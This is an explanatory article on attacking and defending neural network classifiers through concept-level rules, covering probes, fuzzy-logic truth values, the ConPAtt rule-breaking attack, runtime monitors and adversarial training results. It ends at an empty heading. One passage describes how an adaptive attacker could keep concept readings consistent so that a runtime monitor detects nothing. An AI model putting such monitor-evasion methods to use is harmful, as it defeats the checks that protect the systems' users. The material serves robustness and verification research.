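# Adversarial retraining and runtime monitoring against concept-level violations in neural networks

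## What is a concept-level violation?

A concept-level violation occurs when a neural network's class prediction and its internal readings of concepts, which are properties that people can name, together break a rule that connects them. For example, a stop sign is the only road sign that is both red and octagonal, so a sign with both properties must be a stop sign. A network that recognises signs from photographs can break this rule by rating "stop sign" as unlikely even when its internal values clearly indicate that the sign is red and octagonal.

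The usual test of a classifier compares only its final answer with the correct label, so it can miss a concept-level violation. For example, suppose the rule is that a sign without eight sides is not a stop sign. An attacker can alter a photograph of a stop sign so that the network still outputs "stop sign" but its internal values no longer indicate an octagon. This breaks the rule, but the answer still counts as accurate because it matches the label.

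Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) proposed searching for inputs that break such rules and retraining the network on them. They also suggested using the rules in a runtime monitor, a check that runs beside the network and accepts, flags or corrects each prediction. Their short position paper, *Attack logics, not outputs*, contains no experiments.

### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier assigns an input a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest confidence. An image input is a grid of pixel values, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each internal value influences the next, until the predictions match the labels on a large set of examples.

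An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network errs. The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, usually to any one pixel. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) is a later preprint under the same main title that tests the proposal. It sets ε to 0.3, chosen after trying a range of values on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and keeps that value for traffic signs. With this large limit, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 may end up anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so the results concern changes that a person may well notice.

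The standard method for finding such inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first computes a gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then changes each pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the error. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted range, a correction called projection. The attacker repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the result.

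### Reading concepts from hidden layers

The hidden layers of a neural network sit between the input pixels and the output class confidences. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. Dankworth and Schwalbe rely on the observation that traffic-sign networks tend to represent colour and shape in these layers without being explicitly trained to, since colour and shape help to separate the classes.

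A concept probe recovers this information. The probe is a small classifier that uses the activations of one hidden layer to predict whether a single concept is present. To build one for "octagonal", a researcher collects images with and without octagons, runs them through the trained network, and records the activations at the chosen layer. The researcher then fits a linear model to these activations. The model multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, called the concept reading. The network's own weights stay fixed, so its class predictions do not change. Geometrically, a linear probe divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary, and activations on one side count as "octagonal".

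The choice of images matters more than the choice of model. In real photographs, an octagon nearly always carries the word STOP, so a probe that had learned to detect the lettering would appear to detect octagons. Dankworth and colleagues therefore generated 7,227 artificial signs, each combining a shape, a colour scheme and a symbol on a random background, such as blue, diamond-shaped stop signs and yellow triangles with a 100 km/h limit. For each concept, they trained five linear classifiers and averaged their weights. They tried up to three layers per network because some concepts may appear in early layers and fade in later ones. They also included some of the original task images so that the probes would work on more than artificial signs. Such probes perform much better for some concepts than for others.

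A concept rule is a logical statement that links concepts to classes. "Red and octagonal implies stop sign" gives a sufficient condition for the class, and "not octagonal implies not stop sign" gives a necessary one. Dankworth and Schwalbe write every rule as a chain of implications. Each implication has concepts joined by "and" on the left and classes joined by "or" on the right, and any concept or class may be negated. They prove that any logical statement about concepts and classes can be written in this form. For handwritten digits, one rule in the later preprint is that two crossing strokes imply a four or a seven.

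People write these rules and sometimes get them wrong. Dankworth and colleagues list eight rules for traffic signs, all of them "if and only if" statements. Under one rule, a sign is "no entry" if and only if it is circular and white with a red border. But another rule in the list requires a 30 km/h sign to have the same features, so a network that reads a 30 km/h sign correctly in every respect breaks the no-entry rule. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022), which checked whether the body parts in an image belonged to a detected person, makes the general point that a breach of a rule need not correspond to a real error.

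How hard it is to break a rule on purpose depends on the attacker's access and knowledge. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the network's internals, including the weights, which PGD needs to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and computes the attack against the defended system as a whole. An attacker who has all the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the monitor has white-box access to the classifier but is not adaptive. An adaptive attacker would look for an image that changes the predicted class while keeping the concept readings consistent with the new class, so that the monitor detects no violation.

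### Wrong class, wrong reading, wrong link

A broken rule shows that the readings and the class don't fit together, but not where the error is. The table shows four cases of the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", with red read correctly in all of them.

| Sign in the photograph | Reading for "octagonal" | Class output | The rule | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | present | another sign | broken | the class does not follow from correct readings |
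| Stop sign | absent | another sign | holds | reading and class are both wrong, but they agree |
| Stop sign | absent | stop sign | holds | the reading is wrong |
| Red, round sign | present | correct sign | broken | the reading is wrong |

A network can miss a stop sign without violating the rule if it also misses the octagon. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect ordinary attacks to often have this effect, because they only have to change the class, and suppressing "red" in an early layer may be an easy way to do that. An attack on the rule itself, which they call a concept-based property attack (ConPAtt), has to lower the score for the class while keeping the scores for red and octagonal high. In their position paper, they guess that concepts are easier to attack than the link between concepts and class, because concept readings are already noisy.

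The third case breaks a different rule, "not octagonal implies not stop sign", which is one reason to write rules in both directions. The last case is awkward for using rules as an alarm, because the alarm sounds even though the network's answer is right.

The probe is added to the network and plays no part in the classification. Later layers compute the class from the same activations that the probe uses, but they never receive the probe's reading. If the reading for "octagonal" is wrong, the activations may not encode the octagon, or they may encode it in a form that this probe fails to detect. The network is at fault only in the first case. A "wrong link" is therefore always a mismatch between the class and the probes' readings, and it is evidence about the network's own processing only as far as the probes can be trusted.

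### How a rule gets a truth value

Readings and confidences are rarely exactly 0 or 1, and ordinary logic can't represent a sign that is red to degree 0.9. Rounding them at 0.5 makes ordinary logic applicable, but it discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. It also leaves PGD without a usable gradient, because a small change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded values unchanged.

Fuzzy logic keeps degrees of truth between 0 and 1. It computes "not a" as 1 − a and replaces "and" with a function called a t-norm. A t-norm must match ordinary "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1, must not fall when either input rises, and must give the same result regardless of the order or grouping of the inputs. The three standard t-norms are the product t-norm, which multiplies the two values; the minimum, or Gödel, t-norm, which takes the smaller one; and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, which adds them, subtracts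 1, and replaces a negative result with 0.

Suppose the reading for red is 0.9, the reading for octagonal is 0.8, and the confidence in "stop sign" is 0.3. Let A be "red and octagonal" and B be "stop sign", with "A implies B" defined as "not (A and not B)". Since B is 0.3, "not B" is 0.7 in all three logics.

| t-norm | A | A and not B | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.504 | 0.496 |
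| Minimum | min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8 | min(0.8, 0.7) = 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 |

The same three numbers make the rule mostly false, about half true or mostly true. A monitor with its alarm at 0.5 would raise it clearly under the minimum, by a hair under the product, and not at all under Łukasiewicz. (Rounding first makes the rule plainly false, since both concepts count as present and the class as absent.)

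Łukasiewicz is more lenient because its truth value is the sum of the doubt about red (0.1), the doubt about octagonal (0.2) and the confidence in "stop sign" (0.3), capped at 1. Under the minimum, the truth value is only the largest of those amounts. The gap widens as rules get longer. For example, a rule might have five concepts, each with a reading of 0.8, and a class with confidence 0. All five concepts are probably present and the class is certainly not, yet the five doubts of 0.2 add up to 1, so the rule is completely true under Łukasiewicz. The product gives about 0.67 and the minimum gives 0.2. Dankworth and colleagues used the minimum for images and the product for a separate experiment on program code.

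The three functions also produce different gradients for a search like PGD. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, point out that the product's gradients shrink when any value approaches 0, that the minimum passes a gradient only to the smallest value, and that Łukasiewicz passes one to every value until the conjunction reaches 0.

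"Not (A and not B)" is only one way to define "if A, then B". Another common definition, the residuated implication, makes the rule fully true whenever B is at least as large as A. Otherwise, under the product, it gives B divided by A. In the example, this is 0.3 / 0.72, or about 0.42, which is fairly close to the first definition's result. The residuated implication works poorly when both values are small. With A at 0.02 and B at 0.01, practically nothing is present, but it still gives 0.5, while the first definition gives 0.98. In preliminary experiments, Schwalbe and colleagues found that the residuated implication produced many false alarms at small values, and they used the first definition for most of their work.

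This arithmetic assumes that the inputs are meaningful degrees of truth. If a reading of 0.9 does not indicate a higher chance that the concept is present than a reading of 0.8, the rule's truth value cannot be interpreted. Both Schwalbe and colleagues and the 2026 preprint therefore calibrate their probes, adjusting the readings until they match how often the concept occurs.

### Rules that hold because nothing was detected

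An implication with a false premise is vacuously true. For example, "If this sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign" is true of a blue circle, whatever class the network assigns to it. In the worked example, if the reading for red drops from 0.9 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the rule's truth value rises to 0.972 under the product, 0.95 under the minimum and 1 under Łukasiewicz, even though the confidence in "stop sign" is still low.

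A rule whose premise has a truth value of exactly 0 is fully true under every fuzzy implication that meets the definition in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024). The definition requires the implication to have the value 1 when premise and conclusion are both 0, and never to decrease as the conclusion's value rises.

Rule compliance is the share of rules that hold, averaged over inputs and rules. It can seriously overstate how soundly a network reasons, because most images have nothing to do with any given rule and so satisfy it automatically. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) illustrates this with the rule "all ravens are black". Things that are neither black nor ravens all satisfy the rule, and a data set has far more of them than it has ravens.

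By a rough calculation, compliance with the eight traffic-sign rules would be at least 0.875 even if the probes never detected anything, assuming each two-way rule counts once. Each rule requires a class and its concepts to occur together, so without detections it would fail only when the network predicted that class. The network predicts one class per image, so at most one of the eight rules could fail on each image. If a third of the predictions were for those eight classes, compliance would be about 0.96.

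Experiments by Dankworth and colleagues show that a network can score high on compliance and still classify badly. They added a small coloured rectangle to images of signs, with a different colour for each class, so that a network could learn the rectangle and ignore the sign. A vision transformer trained on these images reached an F1 score of only 0.132 on the original images, compared with 0.917 for the same architecture with normal training. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect. Yet the nearly useless network had a compliance of 0.869 and the good one 0.827. The useless network's compliance varied by 0.067 between training runs, so these figures do not establish that it was more compliant, but they do show that compliance failed to reveal the problem. The compliance of another network, VGG-16, rose from 0.910 to 0.955 after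 retraining on PGD examples, although six of the eight rules need a symbol and the network's probes for symbols such as "STOP" or "50" had stopped detecting almost anything.

Rewarding a network for satisfying rules during training can make its concept predictions worse. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built a small data set of coloured shapes in which blue things are circles, green things are squares, and so on for four pairs. They gave the network labels for the shapes only, plus one rule, "blue implies circle", in its product form. The network predicted the colours correctly at the start, but by the end of training it no longer predicted blue for anything.

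The cause is the many samples that are neither blue nor circular. If one of them has a reading of 0.1 for blue and 0.1 for circle, the rule's truth value is 0.91, and it rises nine times faster when the blue reading falls than when the circle reading rises. Each such sample changes the network only a little, but these samples are the majority and all change it in the same direction. Takemura and Inoue describe the same problem with digits. Their network gets no labelled sixes, only the rule that an image is a six if it looks like a nine when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule perfectly by never outputting "nine" for a rotated image, and it then learns nothing about sixes.

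A rule can also hold when its premise is true but the network has the concepts wrong. In another task from Takemura and Inoue, a network sees pairs of digits with their sums and has to work out the digits for itself. The sums 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 are enough to identify 0 and 1, but 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 are not enough to identify 2, 3 and 4. A network that takes every 2 for a 3, every 3 for a 2 and every 4 for a 3 still gets both sums right. Three assignments fit all four sums, and only one is correct. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut and notes that accuracy on the labels cannot distinguish it from the intended solution. Concept probes are less prone to this problem because they learn from images with concept labels and do not have to infer the concepts from the rules. They are still fully exposed to vacuous truth, so Dankworth and colleagues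 judge their retrained networks by F1 and measure compliance only to check that an attack has moved it in the intended direction.

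## How are inputs that break a concept rule found?

The search works like an ordinary adversarial attack, except that it lowers the truth value of a concept rule instead of the network's confidence in the correct class. Dankworth and Schwalbe define this search, ConPAtt, for a network with concept probes attached, which gives class confidences f(x) and concept readings c(x) for each image x.

Given an image x for which a rule holds, a ConPAtt searches for the smallest change δ such that the confidences f(x + δ) and the readings c(x + δ) together make the rule false. The attacker chooses how to measure the size of δ, for example by the largest change to any pixel. In their experiments, Dankworth and colleagues used PGD, which fixes a limit on the size of δ in advance and pushes the rule's truth value as low as it can within that limit, rather than searching for the smallest change.

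A rule may consist of several implications, and the attacker only has to break one. An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side is false. To break "crossing implies four or seven", for example, the attacker needs a high reading for the crossing and low confidence in both digits.

The 2025 definition explicitly allows negated concepts, as in "not octagonal implies not stop sign". The formula in the 2026 preprint omits the negation signs, although the preprint's introduction uses the same example and its digit rules need them. Fourteen of the preprint's 21 MNIST rules have a digit on the left and its strokes on the right, such as "zero implies circle". Putting the concept on the left requires negation, which gives "not circle implies not zero".

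The definition also assumes that the rule holds before the attack, but the published digit rules sometimes make this impossible. One rule requires every eight to contain a crossing, and another permits crossings only in fours and sevens. Any image that the network classifies as an eight therefore breaks one of these rules, whether or not the probes detect a crossing.

### Ordinary attacks as rules without concepts

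An ordinary attack is a ConPAtt on a rule with no concept condition. The left side of such a rule is "true", which holds for every image. The rule "true implies stop sign" fails when the network predicts anything other than "stop sign". For a photograph of a stop sign, breaking this rule is an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, such as "50 km/h", and breaks the rule "true implies not 50 km/h".

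The same notation covers an attack on the concepts alone. The rule "this sign is red and octagonal" fails when the reading for either concept drops, whether or not the class changes. Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest comparing this attack with the ordinary one and with the attack on the full rule, to find out whether the concepts or their link to the class is easier to break. The 2026 preprint compares the ordinary attack with the attack on the full rule, but doesn't test an attack on the concepts alone.

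### The containment theorem

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that adding a concept condition can never enlarge the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. Let A stand for the concept condition and B for a single class. The proof has three steps:

1. A combination of confidences and readings breaks "A implies B" only if it satisfies A and lacks B.
2. The ordinary untargeted attack on B succeeds with every combination that lacks B, with or without A.
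3. Every combination that breaks the rule is therefore also a success for the ordinary attack.

The same argument holds for a targeted attack, with "not B" in place of B. Adding a concept to A can only remove combinations from the set. The result also holds for images, so any image within the perturbation limit that breaks "A implies B" is also a success for the ordinary attack on B.

The proof assumes that every statement is either true or false, but it also holds in fuzzy logic if a truth value below 0.5 counts as false. With "A implies B" defined as "not (A and not B)", all three standard t-norms give a value below 0.5 only when A is above 0.5 and B is below it. Both attacks must then use the same threshold for the class. Otherwise the containment can fail, because a network with many classes may predict "stop sign" at a confidence of 0.4 if every other class scores lower.

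Dankworth and Schwalbe state the theorem only for class outputs, and in that form it has little content. If confidences and readings can combine freely, any class output that lacks B can appear alongside readings that satisfy A, so the two sets of class outputs are equal. The rule attack has a smaller target only if the readings count as part of the output, or if the comparison covers only outputs that the network can produce from images within the limit.

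The theorem also doesn't show that the search is faster. The attacker still searches all images within the perturbation limit, but fewer of them are acceptable results, which may make the search harder. An attacker who tried images at random would need at least as many attempts to break the rule as to change the class. For a gradient search, the outcome depends on how well the gradients lead to an acceptable result. Dankworth and Schwalbe hypothesise that the search is reduced in practice and that rule-breaking inputs are especially informative for retraining. The theorem doesn't address what a network learns from an input.

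An experiment on program code suggests that rule-breaking inputs can be rare. Dankworth and colleagues trained a small language model, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3.5, to judge whether a C function contains a security flaw. Under their rule, certain signs of a memory error, such as an unsafe memory operation without a bounds check, together imply a vulnerability. Pixel changes make no sense for code, so they applied random chains of one to four edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a parameter or inserting dead code. They kept the edited functions that flipped the model's answer or the truth value of the rule. On average, each run produced 27,032 of the first kind and 2,536 of the second.

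The second number is about a tenth of the first, which is consistent with a smaller target. But this comparison doesn't directly test the theorem, because an edit can flip the rule by changing the concept readings without changing the answer, so the second set need not lie inside the first. The preprint also doesn't report how many edited functions each search tried.

On images, too, an attacker can break a rule without causing a wrong answer. Suppose the rule is "not octagonal implies not stop sign" and the image is a photograph of a stop sign. The matching ordinary attack is a targeted one towards "stop sign", which succeeds before the attacker changes anything because the network already gives that answer. The theorem still holds, but the rule-breaking image is correctly classified. Likewise, an attacker can make the probes detect a red octagon on a blue, round sign while the class stays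 correct. Breaking "A implies B" guarantees a misclassification only if the image belongs to class B.

### Where the gradient goes

To run PGD on a rule, the attacker treats the network, the probes and the fuzzy formula as one function that takes an image and returns a truth value. The attacker uses the gradient of this value with respect to the pixels to lower it. This requires the weights of both the network and the probes. The probes add only a few operations to each step.

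In the earlier worked example, the reading for "red" is 0.9, the reading for "octagonal" is 0.8, and the confidence in "stop sign" is 0.3. Under the product t-norm, the truth value of "red and octagonal implies stop sign" is

v = 1 − red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign).

The derivative of v with respect to "stop sign" is red × octagonal, or 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For "red", it is −octagonal × (1 − stop sign), or −0.8 × 0.7 = −0.56. For "octagonal", it is −red × (1 − stop sign), or −0.9 × 0.7 = −0.63. The attacker wants v to fall, so the step lowers "stop sign" and raises both concept readings. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) studied such derivatives for training, which moves in the opposite direction from the attack and uses them to determine how a network's predictions should change to fit a rule.

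Under the minimum t-norm, v is either the confidence in "stop sign" or 1 minus the smaller concept reading, whichever is larger. Here these are 0.3 and 0.2, so v is 0.3. It depends only on the confidence in "stop sign", so both concepts get a gradient of 0. The table shows the derivatives as the confidence in "stop sign" falls and the two concept readings stay constant.

| Confidence in "stop sign" | t-norm | Derivative for "stop sign" | Derivative for "red" | Derivative for "octagonal" |
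|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Product | 0.72 | −0.008 | −0.009 |
| 0.99 | Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Product | 0.72 | −0.56 | −0.63 |
| 0.3 | Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Product | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.81 |
| 0.1 | Minimum | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An attack on a correctly classified stop sign usually starts near the top of the table, where the class matters far more than the concepts. Under the product, the imbalance is smaller in practice than in the table, because the full gradient multiplies each number by how much a pixel affects that confidence or reading. A confidence close to 1 usually responds only weakly to small changes.

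Under the minimum, the first steps push in the same direction as an ordinary attack on the class. Those steps don't protect the concept readings, so a change that lowers "stop sign" may lower "octagonal" as well. The gradient switches to the weaker concept only when its reading is below 1 minus the confidence in the class. After that, the search may alternate between raising a concept's reading and lowering the confidence in the class. This matters for the image experiments, where Dankworth and colleagues used the minimum.

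The choice of implication also affects the search. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* points out that, with the minimum t-norm, the residuated implication equals B whenever B is smaller than A, so its gradient never changes the premise. An attacker who used it would lower the class score without trying to keep the concepts present. The 2026 preprint names the t-norm used in its image experiments but not the implication. Its proof that any logical statement fits the standard form rewrites the implication as "not A or B", which suggests that the experiments use the definition in the table.

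### Searching backwards through the layers

A gradient search may miss a rule-breaking image that exists. The 2025 paper sketches another approach in an appendix, which relies on the flat boundary of a linear probe. Each concept is then a half-space, the region on one side of its probe's boundary. A rule-breaking image must produce activations on the side of each boundary that the violation requires.

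The search starts near the output with the region of activations for which the network does not predict the class. It then computes the region's preimage, which is the set of activations one layer back that lead into it. If a concept probe reads from that layer, the search keeps only the part of the preimage inside the concept's half-space. It repeats these two steps back to the earliest layer with a probe. Any image that breaks the rule must have activations in the region that remains. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect this to be efficient because it takes a single backward pass and each half-space removes part of the region.

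The hard part is computing the preimages. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron therefore behaves in one of two ways, depending on the sign of its input, and a layer with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. A region with flat sides can split into many such regions when it is traced back through a layer. In a small worked example in *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of methods for certifying networks, the preimage consists of four pieces one layer back and 16 at the input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, call exact preimages intractable at scale for this reason. The concept half-spaces would remove some pieces, but the appendix contains no argument that they would remove enough to keep the number manageable.

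The appendix also claims that, in the forward direction, the region always remains a single connected polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. This is wrong for ReLU networks. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) shows that the output region can be a dented shape made up of several polytopes. A later half-space can then split it into separate pieces. For example, with two neurons, ReLU bends the line from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) into an L that runs from (0, 1) to the origin and on to (1, 0). If a concept requires the two activations to add up to at least 0.5, this removes the corner of the L and leaves two separate pieces.

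Approximation might make the half-space search workable. Zhang and colleagues replace the network with simpler linear bounds and repeatedly split the input region to tighten them. This gives an outer region that contains the whole preimage and an inner region that lies entirely inside it. If the method were applied to a concept rule, every point in the inner region would break the rule, and an empty outer region would prove that no input does. But the half-space search remains untested. The 2026 preprint drops the appendix and reports only gradient attacks on images.

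### Results on networks before retraining

Dankworth and colleagues attacked five kinds of image classifier before any retraining. LeNet-5, M3, ResNet-8 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives averages over several training runs. "Misclassified" is the share of cases in which the attack led to a wrong class, and "compliance" is short for rule compliance.

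| Data | Network | Misclassified under PGD | Misclassified under ConPAtt | Compliance before attack | Compliance under ConPAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.898 | 0.401 | 0.926 | 0.830 |
| MNIST | M3 | 0.627 | 0.381 | 0.982 | 0.855 |
| MNIST | ResNet-8 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.987 | 0.939 |
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| MNIST | ViT | 0.570 | 0.355 | 0.958 | 0.903 |
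| Traffic signs | LeNet-5 | 0.943 | 0.689 | 0.937 | 0.212 |
| Traffic signs | M3 | 0.886 | 0.767 | 0.938 | 0.850 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-8 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.606 |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.910 | 0.879 |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.827 | 0.272 |

ConPAtt usually causes fewer misclassifications than PGD, as expected given its different goal. On LeNet-5 with digits, it changes the class in 40.1% of cases, against 89.8% for PGD, though its rate varies widely between runs (standard deviation of 26.1 percentage points). Most of the digit rules can be broken while the class stays correct, so a low misclassification rate doesn't mean that the attack failed. On traffic signs, the perturbation limit of 0.3 is so large that three of the five networks misclassify nearly every image under either attack, so their misclassification rates can't distinguish the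 two.

Compliance is closer to what ConPAtt is meant to change, and it falls in all ten rows. Dankworth and colleagues also report that ConPAtt lowers compliance more than PGD does. But the preprint doesn't report the attack's success rate by its own definition, which is the share of images on which the rules held before the attack and at least one failed afterwards.

The falls in compliance are hard to compare between the two datasets. The network outputs one digit per image, so most of the rules that start from a digit hold automatically. By a rough count, at most seven of the 21 digit rules can fail at once, so compliance on MNIST can't drop below about 0.67. The eight traffic-sign rules have no such floor. VGG-16's fall from 0.985 to 0.821 on digits is therefore about half of the largest possible fall, although it looks modest beside the traffic-sign results.

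A network can also lose almost all its accuracy without breaking many more rules. VGG-16 misclassifies 99.9% of the attacked traffic signs, but its compliance falls only from 0.910 to 0.879. Out of eight rules, it breaks about 0.7 per image before the attack and just under one afterwards.

LeNet-5 shows the opposite pattern. Its compliance on traffic signs falls from 0.937 to 0.212, so the average attacked image breaks 6.3 of the eight rules. At most one of these can fail because the network predicts a class whose concepts are missing. The other 5.3 or more must fail because the probes report every concept of a class that the network does not predict. Only two of the eight rules involve no symbol, so on average the probes must report more than three different symbols on the same sign, such as "30", "50" and "STOP", which no real sign combines. The attack therefore succeeds mainly by producing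 false concept readings, and is weak evidence of whether the network predicts the wrong class from concepts it has read correctly.

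## What does adversarial training achieve, and at what cost?

Adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks like PGD, trains the network on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. For almost a decade, researchers have measured its effect on ordinary classifiers, which have no concept probes or rules. Their results are the baseline for any claim that retraining on rule-breaking inputs works better.

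### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. The loss is near 0 when the network gives the correct class a high confidence, and it grows as that confidence falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation limit:

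min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its label, L the loss, and δ a change of at most ε to each pixel. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimize that worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss were close to 0 on every image, no attack within the limit could succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

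One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and run PGD on each of them against the network's current weights, starting from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The next batch is attacked with the new weights in place, so the attack keeps up with the network.

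The weight update may not lower the worst-case loss, because the new weights may have a different worst perturbation. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient taken at the worst perturbation does give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth, and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that gradient attacks rarely miss a much worse perturbation, but it doesn't rule one out. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack could lower it.

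### Retraining on a fixed batch

An approach that needs less computation starts from a trained network. The researcher attacks it once, stores the resulting images, and continues training on this fixed set, usually mixed with clean images. With a ten-step attack, 100 passes of full adversarial training take 1,000 attack steps per image, compared with ten for the fixed set.

Training on a fixed batch of stored perturbations changes the objective, because those perturbations were the worst ones for the old weights. Once the weights change, other perturbations may be worse, and the training doesn't search for them. The network can get every stored image right and still fail against a new attack. This weakness comes from keeping the batch fixed, not from starting with a trained network, which could also be trained further with new attacks at every step.

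Mądry and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They trained some networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step where PGD takes many small ones. FGSM produces a narrow range of examples, and at large ε the networks overfitted to them and had no robustness to PGD. They also note that training on adversarial examples made for other networks doesn't stop a white-box attacker, who can run PGD on the newly trained network. Both cases differ somewhat from storing examples made from an earlier state of the same network, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how much robustness is lost by using a fixed batch.

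### MNIST at ε = 0.3

Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, the same limit that Dankworth and colleagues later used. With ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% of digits attacked with FGSM. With adversarial training, it classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack, which ran PGD for 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Accuracy was 93.2% under a weaker attack of 40 steps from a single starting point, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness by almost four points.

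MNIST is unusually easy to defend at this limit. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a change of 0.3 can't push such a pixel past mid-grey. A network could therefore undo most of the attack by rounding every pixel to black or white, which wouldn't work for photographs.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a much smaller limit of 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so this allows a change of eight levels, or about 0.031. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was still only 45.8%. Network size also mattered, as very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

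### The best results on photographs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It ranks them by robust accuracy, using the AutoAttack figure unless a stronger attack has produced a lower one. As of April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 entry was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score for a vision transformer, but the score is self-reported and the leaderboard doesn't list the network. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack.

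| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, which they give as 71.07%. The gain is about 1.3 points over the 73.71% from Bartoldson and colleagues. The leaderboard also lists MeanSparse, which scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%.

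Much of the progress since 2017 comes from more training data, which image generators can supply. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on only the original CIFAR-10 images and got a robust accuracy of 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every original one, the same architecture's robust accuracy rose to 73.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test it at the smaller limit of 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, which contains roughly a billion images from the web. The model beat the earlier ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. The previous leading model scored about 59.6% at 4/255, which implies a robust accuracy of about 71% for the new one. Bunzel (2026), in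 *VanillaBench*, found a much lower mean of 46.7% across 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models at 4/255 under AutoAttack.

These limits are far below the 0.3 that Dankworth and colleagues used for traffic signs. A limit of 0.3 allows a change of about 76 brightness levels, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, so the robust accuracies in this literature are of little use for predicting robust accuracy in that setting.

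### Lost clean accuracy

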